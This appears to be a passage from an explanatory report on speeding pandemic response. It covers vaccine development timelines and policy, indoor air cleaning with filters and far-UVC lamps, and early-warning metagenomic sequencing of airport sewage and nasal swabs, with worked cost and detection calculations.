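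Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This saved time but risked money, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. Companies rarely accept that risk alone, so the government paid for much of the manufacturing and promised to buy the doses. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and more than $30 billion by January 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler.

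In early March 2020, researchers in Queensland, Australia, planned to run full-scale manufacturing alongside trials, according to *Disease X ver1.0*. That December, Australia dropped a University of Queensland vaccine because it made some volunteers falsely test positive for HIV.

Operation Warp Speed spread its risk across six vaccines of three types. If each had a 40% chance of working and their outcomes were independent, the chance of all six failing would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Two vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason, which is why the government wanted several types.

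Hurrying one step can slow another. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose and might be giving people more than they needed. Moderna's original dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA and Pfizer's contained 30, and Moderna later halved its dose for boosters. When factory output limits supply, halving the dose doubles the number of people who can be protected, so spending a few weeks finding the right dose may do more good than saving those weeks.

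The Covid vaccines went through the same steps as other vaccines, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* adds that companies applied for approval with more data on effectiveness than usual. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* concludes that the breakthrough was organizational, since the vaccine technologies existed before 2020 and the government's money and guarantees let companies overlap the work. This is persuasive about the years that usually pass between trials, but less so about the 89 days of doses and follow-up, which remained in the schedule despite almost unlimited money.

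### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission. It aims to have a vaccine authorized and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat, along with tests and a first set of treatments. The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on January 30, 2020, so the deadline would have been May 9, six days before the United States announced Operation Warp Speed.

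Overlapping the steps isn't enough to shrink the 2020 schedule to 100 days, because the doses and follow-up in phase 3 would take 89 of them. The Mission therefore moves work to before the outbreak. Companies would develop a method of making vaccines, called a platform, and test it on known germs, so that only the genetic sequence has to change for a new germ. Researchers would test prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses, and governments would agree beforehand on trial plans and on when to release emergency money.

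Researchers would also look for correlates of protection, such as an antibody level that reliably predicts that someone won't fall ill. With a known correlate, a regulator can judge a vaccine from blood samples taken a few weeks after the injections instead of waiting for infections. But researchers usually find correlates by studying people who caught the disease, so a correlate for a new germ has to come from related germs.

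In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the Mission, judged that the target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Its scorecard covers 13 diseases, but only three vaccine candidates moved to a later trial phase in the latest year, two into phase 2 and one into phase 3. Research funding in the 2024 fiscal year fell by 18% for Covid and 29% for the other diseases that the scorecard already covered. Funding for H5N1 bird flu was only about $50 million, similar to what earlier coronaviruses received before Covid. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

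Some vaccine development continues. In June 2026 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, promised up to $9.7 million to take a reusable protein platform into a phase 1 trial against H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*.

Coller thinks the 100-day target may be too slow. It assumes a natural germ that emerges from animals in one place, whereas the first sign of an engineered germ may be sick patients in many places. In the fast scenario from RAND's study of masks, half the country's vital workers would be infected by day 79. The study assumed that a vaccine would reach everyone by day 130, which would leave 30 days to make and distribute it if authorization took 100 days. In 2021 the United States took 158 days to vaccinate half its adults.

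Antibody drugs can avoid part of the wait, because they protect people without first training the immune system. Regeneron began a phase 3 trial of its Covid antibodies in early June 2020 and had an emergency authorization by November, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*. But the authorized dose was 2.4 grams, or 24,000 times as much material as a dose of Moderna's vaccine. Antibodies may protect hospital staff early in an outbreak, but factories could not make enough for a whole country.

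### Keeping factories ready

Factories can start sooner if a government maintains warm capacity, meaning factories or production lines kept staffed and ready to raise output quickly in an emergency. In 2012 the US health department chose three partners to maintain such plants, including Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore. In 2020 the department reserved space at the Baltimore plant, where Emergent made the main ingredient of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

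Material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch at Emergent's plant, and in March 2021 the public learned that up to 15 million doses were ruined. FDA inspectors then found poor cleaning and training, and production stopped for about three months. The government ended Emergent's contract in November 2021. Congressional investigators later found that Emergent had to destroy nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

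Emergent had little practice at large-scale production, and it took on two similar products at once. 3M used its spare capacity more successfully in 2020, doubling its mask output in about two months. Its idle machines made the same product that its staff made every day. A vaccine plant could copy this by making an ordinary product with the process it would use in an emergency. mRNA suits this well because a plant that makes a yearly flu shot can switch to another sequence and keep most of its equipment and procedures. The government would need an advance contract letting it interrupt the company's normal production.

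Coller wants the government to maintain manufacturing capacity continuously and to hold a timed yearly drill in which teams develop a vaccine or drug against an invented virus, with the results published. He co-founded the Alliance for mRNA Medicines, so he has an interest in the technology. But a drill would expose problems like Emergent's before an emergency. Swett and Patel, in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, also ask the government to look for investments in warm capacity. They note that one large US biodefense fund can pay only for countermeasures to threats on an official list, so it cannot cover an unknown germ.

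If keeping a vaccine plant ready to produce cost $200 million a year (an invented figure), 20 years would cost $4 billion, less than a third of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. Sustaining that funding in years without an outbreak is harder. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes the program as time-limited, reactive and specific to Covid.

### The US retreat from mRNA

In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) canceled Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5, the department announced it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and would start no new ones at BARDA, its agency for emergency medicines. It let a few late-stage contracts finish. In the announcement, Health Secretary Robert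 F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" and that the money would go to safer and broader platforms, such as whole-virus vaccines.

The first mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of Covid illness in their trials. Their protection against infection later faded and the virus changed, which gives Kennedy's claim some basis, but protection against severe disease lasted longer. The decision also affects lead time. Manufacturers have to grow a virus to make a whole-virus vaccine, while mRNA production needs no chicken eggs and can begin "as soon as the antigen nucleotide sequence is known", as *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains. One cancelled project was for an inhalable powder mRNA vaccine, which might have avoided some delays from vials and freezers.

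In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu shot. It reversed itself a little over a week later, after Moderna promised to run another study once the vaccine was on sale. NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) reports that Moderna held back some planned mRNA research in the meantime, and that the episode and funding cuts scared investors away from smaller companies.

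The FDA approved the flu shot on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the cancellations. BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026) reports that confidence is returning, helped by good trial results for an mRNA cancer vaccine. Sales of flu and cancer vaccines could keep factories and skilled staff in place. But nobody buys a vaccine against a germ that does not exist yet, so work on such vaccines still depends on governments or donors. Erin Abramsohn, a former official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and localities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funding since the start of 2025.

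### Whether the slow steps can be removed

Many supporters of faster vaccines reply that rules cause much of the delay and that societies can change them. The evidence for this is good when regulators already know a vaccine well. On June 30, 2022, the FDA asked companies to update their Covid boosters for new variants of the virus. It authorized the new boosters 62 days later, relying on tests in mice and on human data from a similar booster. Under a pre-approved design, the regulator would extend this approach to new germs by approving the platform in advance and checking only the new sequence. The boosters are weaker evidence for that step, because they targeted a virus that billions of people had already caught or been vaccinated against.

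Human challenge trials could remove the wait for volunteers to catch a disease naturally. Researchers vaccinate volunteers, then deliberately expose them to the germ, so a few dozen people can show whether a vaccine works. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 partly on such evidence. In March 2021, British researchers began exposing 36 healthy young volunteers to the Covid virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. But when the trial began, people had already been receiving vaccines for three months. The researchers had needed time to produce a suitable dose of virus, obtain ethical approval and set up isolation rooms. To save time in a pandemic, a country would have to prepare much of this beforehand.

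Volunteers in cholera challenge trials know roughly what they are risking, because doctors can treat the disease. Nobody can tell volunteers the risk of a new germ, so it is doubtful that their consent would be informed, and generous pay may push poorer people to accept. For a germ as deadly as those in RAND's scenarios, a challenge trial would be indefensible. Regulators would have to rely on animal studies and correlates of protection instead.

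Small trials also miss rare side effects. If none of 100 volunteers has a particular reaction, it could still affect up to about 3% of people, a limit found by dividing three by the number of volunteers. With 15,000 vaccinated volunteers, the limit falls to one in 5,000, which is still too high to rule out the rarest reactions. After the Pfizer vaccine came into use, US monitors found about 11 cases of severe allergic reaction per million doses. At that rate, if a trial gave 22,000 people one dose each, there would be about a quarter of a case on average.

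In 1976 the US government feared a flu pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people within months. It stopped when the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in roughly one person in 100,000, and the pandemic never came. The same risk would have been trivial compared with that of a germ that killed one in ten people, so the right length of safety follow-up depends on how deadly and how widespread the germ is.

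*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* treats approval times based on current ethics rules as choices, and the two months of follow-up are one such choice. A country could shorten the follow-up in an emergency, but the first people vaccinated would then take on some of the risk that trial volunteers normally take. They would need to know this, and if their employer required the vaccine, they would have little choice about taking that risk. Regulators could publish in advance how much follow-up they would require at each level of danger, so that the public could debate the standard before an outbreak.

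## Cleaning indoor air with ventilation, filters and far-UVC light

Clean indoor air protects people from any airborne germ while they wait for a vaccine, as masks do, but without anyone having to remember to wear one. Much of the equipment is already on sale, so the delay comes mostly from installing it in millions of buildings and keeping it running.

People breathe out tiny droplets, and the smallest can float for hours and drift across a room. In the 1930s William and Mildred Wells discovered that these droplets can spread disease. In 1940 they protected Philadelphia schoolchildren from a measles epidemic by putting ultraviolet lamps in classrooms, according to *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (Zimmer, 2026). Most health authorities then neglected the danger for generations. In 2020 the World Health Organization firmly but wrongly stated that Covid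 was not airborne.

### How germs build up in a room

Equivalent air changes per hour measure how many times an hour a room's air is effectively replaced, counting filtering and disinfection as if they supplied fresh air. Because clean air mixes with the dirty air as it arrives, one air change per hour removes about 63% of the airborne germs in an hour, two remove about 86% and three remove about 95%.

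For a room where the air mixes well, Patel and colleagues start from the rate at which the number of germs changes:

dn/dt = S − λn

Here n is the number of germs in the air, S is the number that infected people add each hour, and λ is the total removal rate in equivalent air changes per hour. When the room removes germs as fast as people add them, n stays at S/λ, so the steady concentration is inversely proportional to the total removal rate.

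If an infected person adds 10,000 germs an hour to a room with one air change an hour, the number in the air levels off at 10,000, ignoring germs that die or settle on their own. Adding 2.5 air changes an hour, for a total of 3.5, lowers the number to about 2,860, a cut of 71%. Another 2.5 would lower it only to about 1,670. The first few added changes help most, so the stuffiest rooms should get equipment first.

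When people breathe in many germs, their chance of infection falls by a smaller percentage than the concentration of germs in the air. A 71% cut in concentration lowers the chance of infection from 63% to 25% for someone who would have inhaled one infectious dose, but only from nearly 100% to 94% for someone who would have inhaled ten. The rule is also of little use for two people talking face to face, because each inhales the other's breath before it has mixed with the room's air.

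### What each method costs and how long it takes

The table compares the main methods for a classroom of 200 cubic meters. The figures for fans and portable cleaners are calculated from their airflow. The shop prices and the figures for ventilation and upper-room lamps are rough typical values.

| Method | Changes added per hour | Price per room | Installation | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
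| Box-fan filter (a household fan with filters taped around it) | 6 | $50–$100 | Plug in | Hours, if in stock |
| Portable cleaner with a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter | 1–2.5 each | $150–$500 each | Plug in | Hours, if in stock |
| Better filters in existing ventilation | 1–3 | Under $100 a year | Maintenance staff, if the fan is strong enough | Days to weeks |
| New ventilation | 3–6 | $10,000 or more | Contractor, ducts, permits | 1–3 years |
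| Upper-room ultraviolet | 10 or more | $1,000–$3,000 | Electrician, high enough ceiling | Months |
| Far-UVC | About 10 to over 100 (disputed) | Several thousand dollars | Electrician, or lamps on stands | Months |
| Glycol vapor | Uncertain | Cheap liquid plus a vaporizer | Plug in and set the dose | Days, once regulators allow it |

The box-fan filter is in theory the best value, but it is noisy and takes up floor space. Zimmer reports that many US schools bought air purifiers during the Covid pandemic and later threw them out because the noise was annoying.

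Conventional germicidal lamps use ultraviolet light of 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim it above people's heads. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which guinea pigs breathed air from tuberculosis patients, and 35% were infected without the lamps compared with 9.5% with them. The method depends on air rising into the light and coming back down.

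Glycol vapor resembles theater fog. Patel and colleagues list it among the vapors that people could breathe in a crisis without an immediate severe threat to their health. Triethylene glycol is attractive because gas companies already use it to dry natural gas. US factories make enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floorspace continuously, and some homes as well, according to the estimate in Snyder-Beattie's four-part plan. But ventilation removes the vapor along with the germs, so well-ventilated buildings need more of it. Researchers also need to learn more about how well it works and the effects of breathing it for months.

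### How far-UVC works

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. Most far-UVC lamps contain krypton and chlorine gas and emit light at 222 nanometres. Light at 254 nanometres mainly damages a virus's genes directly. At 222 nanometres, the virus's proteins seem to absorb most of the energy, then either pass it on to the genes or bind to the genes and break them, according to *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024). Human cells are much larger than germs, and the light penetrates only a little way into them, so the lamps can light a whole room while people are in it.

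Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC in a sealed chamber the size of a small bedroom, with three air changes an hour. They sprayed in *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously, waited for the level to settle, and switched on five ceiling lamps. At a strength close to the US exposure limit, live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4%. By the well-mixed rule, if 1.6% of the bacteria remain, the total removal rate must have risen by a factor of 1/0.016, or 62.5, from 3 to about 187 air changes an hour. The lamps therefore added the equivalent of about 184 air changes an hour.

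With exposure near the much stricter international limit, the five lamps cut bacteria by 92%, equivalent to 35 air changes an hour. At a tenth of that strength, they cut bacteria by 29%, or about 1.2 air changes an hour. A portable cleaner in the same chamber would add 6 to 15. The chamber was small and its air mixed well, so the same lamps would be less effective in a large or awkwardly shaped room.

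Buonanno and colleagues then tested far-UVC lamps in an occupied room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The used bedding releases a mouse virus that is harmless to people. Over four months, they turned four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks and sampled the air during normal work. The samples contained 99.8% less infectious virus when the lamps were on. The calculation used for the chamber gives 14,800 extra air changes an hour, but it assumes the air mixes well, and in this room it mixed badly. Allowing for that, the team prefers an estimate of 1,480 or 2,960, and the lower figure could be anywhere from 200 to 3,600.

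Laboratory bench tests, in which researchers blow germs past a lamp in a small tube, suggest a much smaller effect. Buonanno and colleagues calculate from such tests that the light would have needed an intensity of about 42 microwatts per square centimeter to match the chamber result, but Eadie's team measured an average of between 2 and 3. If the bench tests are right, the five lamps were equivalent to about 9 to 12 air changes, not 184. The same reasoning gives about 7 for the mouse room. Seven changes could not have removed 99.8% of the virus there, even allowing for poor mixing, so the bench tests probably understate the effect, or something else in the room helped. Turbulent air and different droplets are possible reasons, but the cause is not settled.

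A planner can allow for this by using the bench figure. Influenza is about eight times as sensitive to the light as the mouse virus, so even on the bench figure, the light in the mouse room would be equivalent to roughly 60 air changes against influenza. An engineered germ could be more resistant to the light.

### Trials in real buildings

Removing germs from the air doesn't always reduce illness. In the largest trial of portable HEPA filters, researchers randomly assigned 91 English care homes, with 1,158 participating residents, to receive filters for one winter or carry on as usual. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions, hospital stays or staff sickness, according to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, published in July 2026.

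The trial can't show why, because nobody measured the air. The filters may have cleaned it while people went on catching germs by touch, or they may not have cleaned it enough. Homes received up to five filters for shared areas and bedroom filters for at most 16 residents. The university reports that homes followed the instructions well. But in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen, who studies exposure to indoor air at Harvard, says it is unclear how often staff switched the filters on. No research staff visited the homes. The result is good evidence about what happens when a busy institution plugs in quiet filters, but weaker evidence about what happens in a room with a verified 2.5 extra air changes.

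The first far-UVC trial in care homes had mixed results. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. Ten homes had no lamps, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than the ten homes without lamps. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

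The researchers warn that finding less benefit with more lamps suggests hidden bias or chance. The more successful home also cleaned its common rooms daily, which only a tenth of the comparison homes did. The infection count included urinary infections, which clean air would not prevent and many of which come from residents' own bacteria. One of the researchers works for UV Medico, which made the lamps.

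Respiratory infections fell by only about 9% in a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in care-home common rooms. Better evidence on far-UVC should come from *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, a trial comparing three years of infections in parts of Canadian care homes that get far-UVC lamps and parts that get identical-looking lamps emitting only visible light.

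These trials test whether clean air lowers ordinary winter illness among people who also share bathrooms, carers and dining tables. In a deadly outbreak, people would try harder to avoid touch and wear masks, so clean air would matter more. But an outbreak would not make staff run devices they had put away.

### Safety, ozone and the supply of lamps

Two bodies set the exposure limits that designers use most. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection allows 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours at 222 nanometers. In 2022 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists raised its limits to 478 for skin, about 20 times the international limit, and about 161 for eyes. The Danish homes used the international limit. Both bodies' limits apply to the dose a person receives, and someone who moves around receives much less than the dose directly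 under a lamp. Eadie and colleagues calculate that the peak strength in their 92% test could have been five times higher without taking the average dose over the international limit.

Krypton-chloride lamps also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths. In 2015 researchers found that the lamps could redden skin, and *Far-UVC*, by Miller, Eadie and colleagues, examines the optical filters that remove the harmful wavelengths. Studies of filtered lamps in animals and people have found no lasting damage to skin or eyes, and *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* describes the light as suitable for occupied rooms. There is no evidence yet from people who have worked under it for decades, and AI systems cannot produce that evidence early.

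Far-UVC also turns some oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with fumes from furniture and cleaning products to form fine particles. As with germs, the ozone level depends on the total rate of removal. If lamps add 10 parts per billion an hour and surfaces absorb ozone at a rate equal to three air changes an hour, the level rises by 2.3 parts per billion (10/4.3) in a room with 1.3 air changes an hour and by 0.26 in a room with 36. Buonanno and colleagues found no increase in the mouse room but acknowledge that its 36 air changes an hour would have hidden one. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, therefore tested commercial lamps in a small conference room with only 1.3. Poorly ventilated rooms gain the most from far-UVC but also build up the most ozone, so designers should combine lamps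 with some fresh air.

Far-UVC lamps are expensive and short-lived, although newer models may do better. They turn only 1–2% of their electricity into far-UVC, cost more than $1,000 per watt of light and last about 4,000 hours. That is five and a half months of continuous use, or about 15 months on the Danish common-room schedule, which runs 13 hours a day with the lamps on two-thirds of the time.

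Each 78-square-meter common room in the Danish trial had five lamps, which together delivered an average of about 1 watt of light over the floor. The light sources alone for that output cost more than $1,000. Lighting the 1.6 billion square meters of workspace that RAND allows for vital workers in the same way would take about 100 million lamps and more than $20 billion. The bench figures suggest that a quarter of the light would be enough for 2.5 air changes against a germ as tough as the mouse virus. That would still take about 25 million lamps, almost certainly many more than the industry now makes in a year. Light-emitting diodes could eventually be much cheaper to mass-produce, but at these wavelengths they convert less than 1% of their electricity into light. AI labor may help researchers find better materials, but manufacturers would still have to build the factories.

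### The targets for vital workplaces and for homes

Patel and colleagues want every vital workplace to have 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour, the amount they calculate is needed when everyone wears a good respirator. Without masks, they calculate that workplaces would need 100,000, far more than any method in the table can provide.

The equipment estimate is based on 16 million workers, each with 100 square meters of space and 3-meter ceilings, for a total of 4.8 billion cubic meters of air. Replacing that air 2.5 times an hour takes 12 billion cubic meters of clean air an hour. A box-fan filter delivers about 1,200 cubic meters an hour, so the country would need 10 million of them. RAND prices them at $100 each, or $1 billion in total, if the government buys them within a year, and at $50 each if it spreads the purchase over three to five years.

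Snyder-Beattie's plan sets a harder goal for germs that live outdoors, as in RAND's saturating scenario. By the end of 2027, it aims to have a guidebook or AI assistant that would let randomly chosen people harden a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials, so that it keeps out between 99.9% and 99.999% of the germs. The work would cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year.

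Cleaning the air once it is indoors can't achieve this. If one room's worth of outside air leaks in each hour, cutting the indoor concentration to a thousandth of the outdoor level would require cleaning the room's full volume of air 999 times an hour. People would instead have to filter the air on its way in and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks out. A HEPA filter catches at least 99.97% of particles, which meets the lower end of the goal if no air leaks around it. The plan suggests that people might make filters from household insulation and use furnace fans to push air through them, but nobody has shown that ordinary households can do this. AI labor could quickly write and improve the instructions, but a family would still need the fan, the filter material and enough tape on the first day.

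### Why buildings change slowly

A school district with 50 schools of 30 classrooms has 1,500 rooms to fit with ceiling lamps. At two rooms a day, one crew of electricians would need 750 working days, and 15 crews would need 50, about one summer holiday. Hiring more crews shortens this delay, unlike the wait between vaccine doses, but electricians would run short if every district wanted them in the same summer. AI labor could draw each room's layout in an afternoon, using three-dimensional models as the Danish team did, but the district would still need the crews, even if Buterin is right that AI will get such devices installed quickly.

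Building codes change indoor air even more slowly. In 2023 ASHRAE, the US society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241 on airborne infection, which sets a classroom rate of 20 liters of clean air a second per person when the risk of infection is high. For 25 people in a 200-cubic-meter room, that comes to 9 air changes an hour, which two box-fan filters would be enough to provide. For comparison, *Exploring Far-UVC* (Benzo, 2025) cites the 5 changes an hour that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends and the 20 for operating rooms. But the standard binds owners only where a government writes it into law, and new codes usually apply only to new buildings and major renovations. If owners replace their ventilation every 20 years, a rule that applies only at replacement would reach half of the buildings after ten years.

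Product approval is slow for some methods and missing for others. US law treats a vapor sold to kill airborne germs as a pesticide, and in 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed one triethylene glycol product only under temporary emergency exemptions in some states. The Food and Drug Administration does not oversee far-UVC, according to Benzo. Manufacturers face fewer hurdles as a result, but cautious buyers such as hospitals have no official approval to rely on. According to *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* in Works in Progress, no single company will pay for the large trials that would persuade these buyers, because its rivals would benefit equally. A government or foundation could pay instead.

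Even funded trials take years. The trial in English care homes collected data from September 2021 to May 2024, and the results came out 26 months later. AI labor might remove most of those 26 months but not the 32 months spent waiting for winters to pass, so it could cut the total time by less than half.

Building owners also have little reason to buy. Suppose a $20,000 system in an office of 50 people saves each of them half a sick day a year, and each sick day costs the employer $300. The employer gains $7,500 a year, while the landlord who paid for the system gains nothing unless the rent goes up. A tenant who may move out in three years would also hesitate to buy one.

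BREATHE, a program of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, has committed up to $156 million over five years to four teams that are building sensors and software to turn on ventilation, filters or lamps when germs appear, according to ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*. The systems are meant to cut respiratory illness by at least 25% and return 10% on the investment. One team will test its system in 60 schools, and another plans a hospital test in 2028. The agency's director wants something it can roll out "in years—not decades", according to CSRwire's *ARPA-H Honored for Driving Breakthrough Innovation in Healthy Indoor Air*.

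Giorgio Buonanno, an Italian environmental engineer who was not part of the mouse-room study, told Zimmer that he doubts the approach is plausible in real buildings. He would rather require a minimum airflow and check it with carbon dioxide sensors. The approach might also fail in an engineered pandemic, because a germ that nobody has seen before might not trigger the sensors. One team's sensor detects specific genetic sequences, from up to 100 germs if all goes well, and another's will recognize 25 germs and allergens. Cleaning that runs all the time doesn't depend on detecting the germ. A government that needs protection before 2030 also can't wait for a prototype due in 2028.

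A government or employer can therefore start with portable filters, box fans, spare filters and better filters for existing ventilation, which all work the day they are installed. It can stockpile them as it does masks. Upper-room and far-UVC lamps take months to deploy in a single building and years across a country. New ventilation takes longest and is cheapest to order when a building is already due for renovation.

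### Checking that a room works

Staff can check a room's ventilation with a carbon dioxide sensor after everyone has left. If the excess over outdoor air falls from 1,200 parts per million to 400 in an hour, the room has ln(1,200/400), or about 1.1, air changes an hour. A badly mixed room needs readings in several places. In the mouse room, measurements at six positions averaged 49 air changes an hour with a spread of 20, while the rate calculated from airflow alone was 36.

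A carbon dioxide sensor can't check filters or ultraviolet lamps, because the gas passes through filters and the light doesn't affect it. To test a filter, a technician can release harmless salt particles and time how fast they disappear. A light meter shows whether a lamp's output has faded, but converting the reading into air changes is uncertain because bench and room tests give different results. Only a test with a live germ can show how many air changes the lamps provide in a particular room.

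Patel and colleagues propose testing how well people can set up the devices, as well as the devices themselves. Workers with no training would calculate how much equipment a controlled room needs and install it, and researchers would then release a tracer germ to see how well they did. A larger test would compare how often flu and Covid spread in isolated military barracks with and without masks, clean air and other controls. Success would not prove that these measures could stop the far more contagious germ in the fast scenario, but if they failed against flu, they would fail against that germ too.

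## Early warning by sequencing sewage and swabs

Clean air protects people whether or not anyone knows about an outbreak, but masks help only once people have been warned. To detect a germ that spreads before anyone looks ill, like the one in RAND's silent scenario, an early-warning system has to sample people who feel well and search for genetic material that shouldn't be there.

Laboratories usually search with PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic code until a machine can detect it. PCR is simple and has historically cost less than the alternatives, according to the Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026). SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares it to pressing Ctrl-F in a document, because it finds only what someone searches for. Some newer tools catch anything that resembles a known germ, but one of them needs a section more than 60% identical to a germ in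 its library, according to Patel and colleagues. The first SARS virus was only about 50% similar to other coronaviruses, so that tool might have missed it in 2002.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find an unknown germ without anyone looking for it specifically. It produces billions of reads, which are strings of genetic letters, and nearly all of them come from bacteria and other things that nobody is worried about.

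### From the airport to the alarm

Airports pump the waste from airplane toilets into triturators, machines that grind it up before it enters the sewer. A device attached to a triturator can siphon off a little at a time, so one bottle holds waste from many of the day's incoming flights. Travelers arriving at some US airports also swab their own noses, and staff pool the swabs and ship them to a laboratory.

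Laboratory technicians extract the genetic material and convert it into a form the sequencer can read, usually double-stranded DNA. If they skip a conversion step, they can miss whole classes of virus. They then load the material into a flow cell, the disposable part where sequencing happens. Software sets aside familiar sequences and flags unfamiliar ones. People examine the flagged sequences, another test confirms the finding, and officials decide whether to tell the public.

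The sequencing times below come from RAND's design. The confirmation time is for measles PCR when the state doesn't ship specimens elsewhere, and comes from the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Expanded testing for measles at The Bureau of Clinical Laboratories (BCL)* (2026). The others are rough typical values.

| Step | Typical time | What AI labor can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A day for pooled sewage, minutes for a swab | Almost nothing |
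| Transport | Hours to several days | Scheduling, but not the journey |
| Extraction and preparation | Up to a day | Little without laboratory robots |
| Sequencing | 12 hours for swabs, 24 for sewage | Almost nothing |
| Computer analysis | Minutes to hours | Most of it |
| Review of flagged reads | Hours to days | Most of it |
| Confirmation | 1–3 days with an existing test, longer if someone has to design one | The design of the test |
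| Public alarm | Days to weeks | Preparing the evidence, but not the decision |

SecureBio already gives flagged reads to frontier models, along with a search tool and a set of rules, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026). Before that, the reviewers were at risk of being overwhelmed by the growing volume of data.

SecureBio has taken about 14 days to get from collecting a sample to a usable result, although its network once did it in seven. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time to three days. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from faster transport, automated laboratory preparation and better use of rented computers, and expects to need little new research. AI labor can plan the courier's route and rewrite the data software, but someone still has to drive the samples to the laboratory.

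### Why the share of reads sets the cost

A germ's relative abundance is the share of all reads in a sample that come from it. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that all human viruses together make up only about one RNA read in 10,000 in city sewage. If a germ's relative abundance is ten times lower, a laboratory has to pay for ten times as many reads to detect it equally well.

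Patel and colleagues count an unknown germ as detected when the same 100-letter segment, never seen before, turns up 100 times in a day. The expected number of sightings is:

Sightings per day = reads per day × relative abundance × chance that a read from the germ contains the segment

Suppose the network should raise the alarm when 1% of people have caught the germ. Infections double every 1.6 days and the laboratory takes two days, so only about 0.42% of people had caught it when the sample was taken from the triturator. RAND assumes that one sewage read in 10,000 would come from the germ if everyone had it, so its relative abundance in this sample is 0.42 in a million, or about 38,000 of 90 billion reads. Each read is about 180 letters long and the germ's genome is 30,000 letters long, so about one germ read in 380 contains any particular segment. That gives about 100 sightings of the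 segment, just enough to raise the alarm.

Nasal swabs need far fewer reads. About one read in 1,000 from an infected person's swab comes from the germ. The machines used for swabs produce reads of about 1,000 letters, so one germ read in 33 contains the segment. If the process takes one day, 515 million reads a day are enough.

The summary by Patel and colleagues recommends different numbers: 145 billion short reads a day from sewage at ten major international airports, and 16 million long reads a day from 10,000 volunteers' nasal swabs. By the formula, the sewage reads would give about 160 sightings, which is more than enough, but the swab reads would give only three. For the swabs to work on their own, they would need 515 million reads a day, which would cost about $129 million a year. Sequencing 90 billion sewage reads a day would cost about $131 million a year. The two kinds of sample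 complement each other, because airplane sewage may be slow to reveal an outbreak that starts inside the United States.

These numbers may be optimistic, since they hold only if infected people shed the new germ into sewage as heavily as the Covid virus. People seem to shed the Covid virus more than other respiratory viruses. If they shed the new germ a tenth as much, sewage sequencing would need ten times as many reads.

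Finding a known virus is much cheaper than finding an unknown one. McLaren of SecureBio estimates that when one person in 1,000 has Covid, detecting it in city sewage takes about $1,000 of sequencing. At RAND's prices, that buys about 530 million reads, of which about 50 would come from the virus. Fifty reads can be enough to recognize a genome already on file, whereas under RAND's rule, an unknown germ takes about 38,000. SecureBio's software also searches for chimeras, which are reads that match a known virus in one part and something foreign in another. An attacker who altered a known virus might leave such reads, and a few could be enough to raise suspicion, but a germ unlike anything on file would leave none.

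### How much warning a network gives

Speed matters as much as the number of reads. In the sewage example, half the population has caught the germ 11 days after the decisive sample. A two-day process therefore gives nine days' warning, and a three-day process gives eight. A 14-day process would report the germ three days after that point. To match the two-day process's warning, it would need about 180 times as much sequencing.

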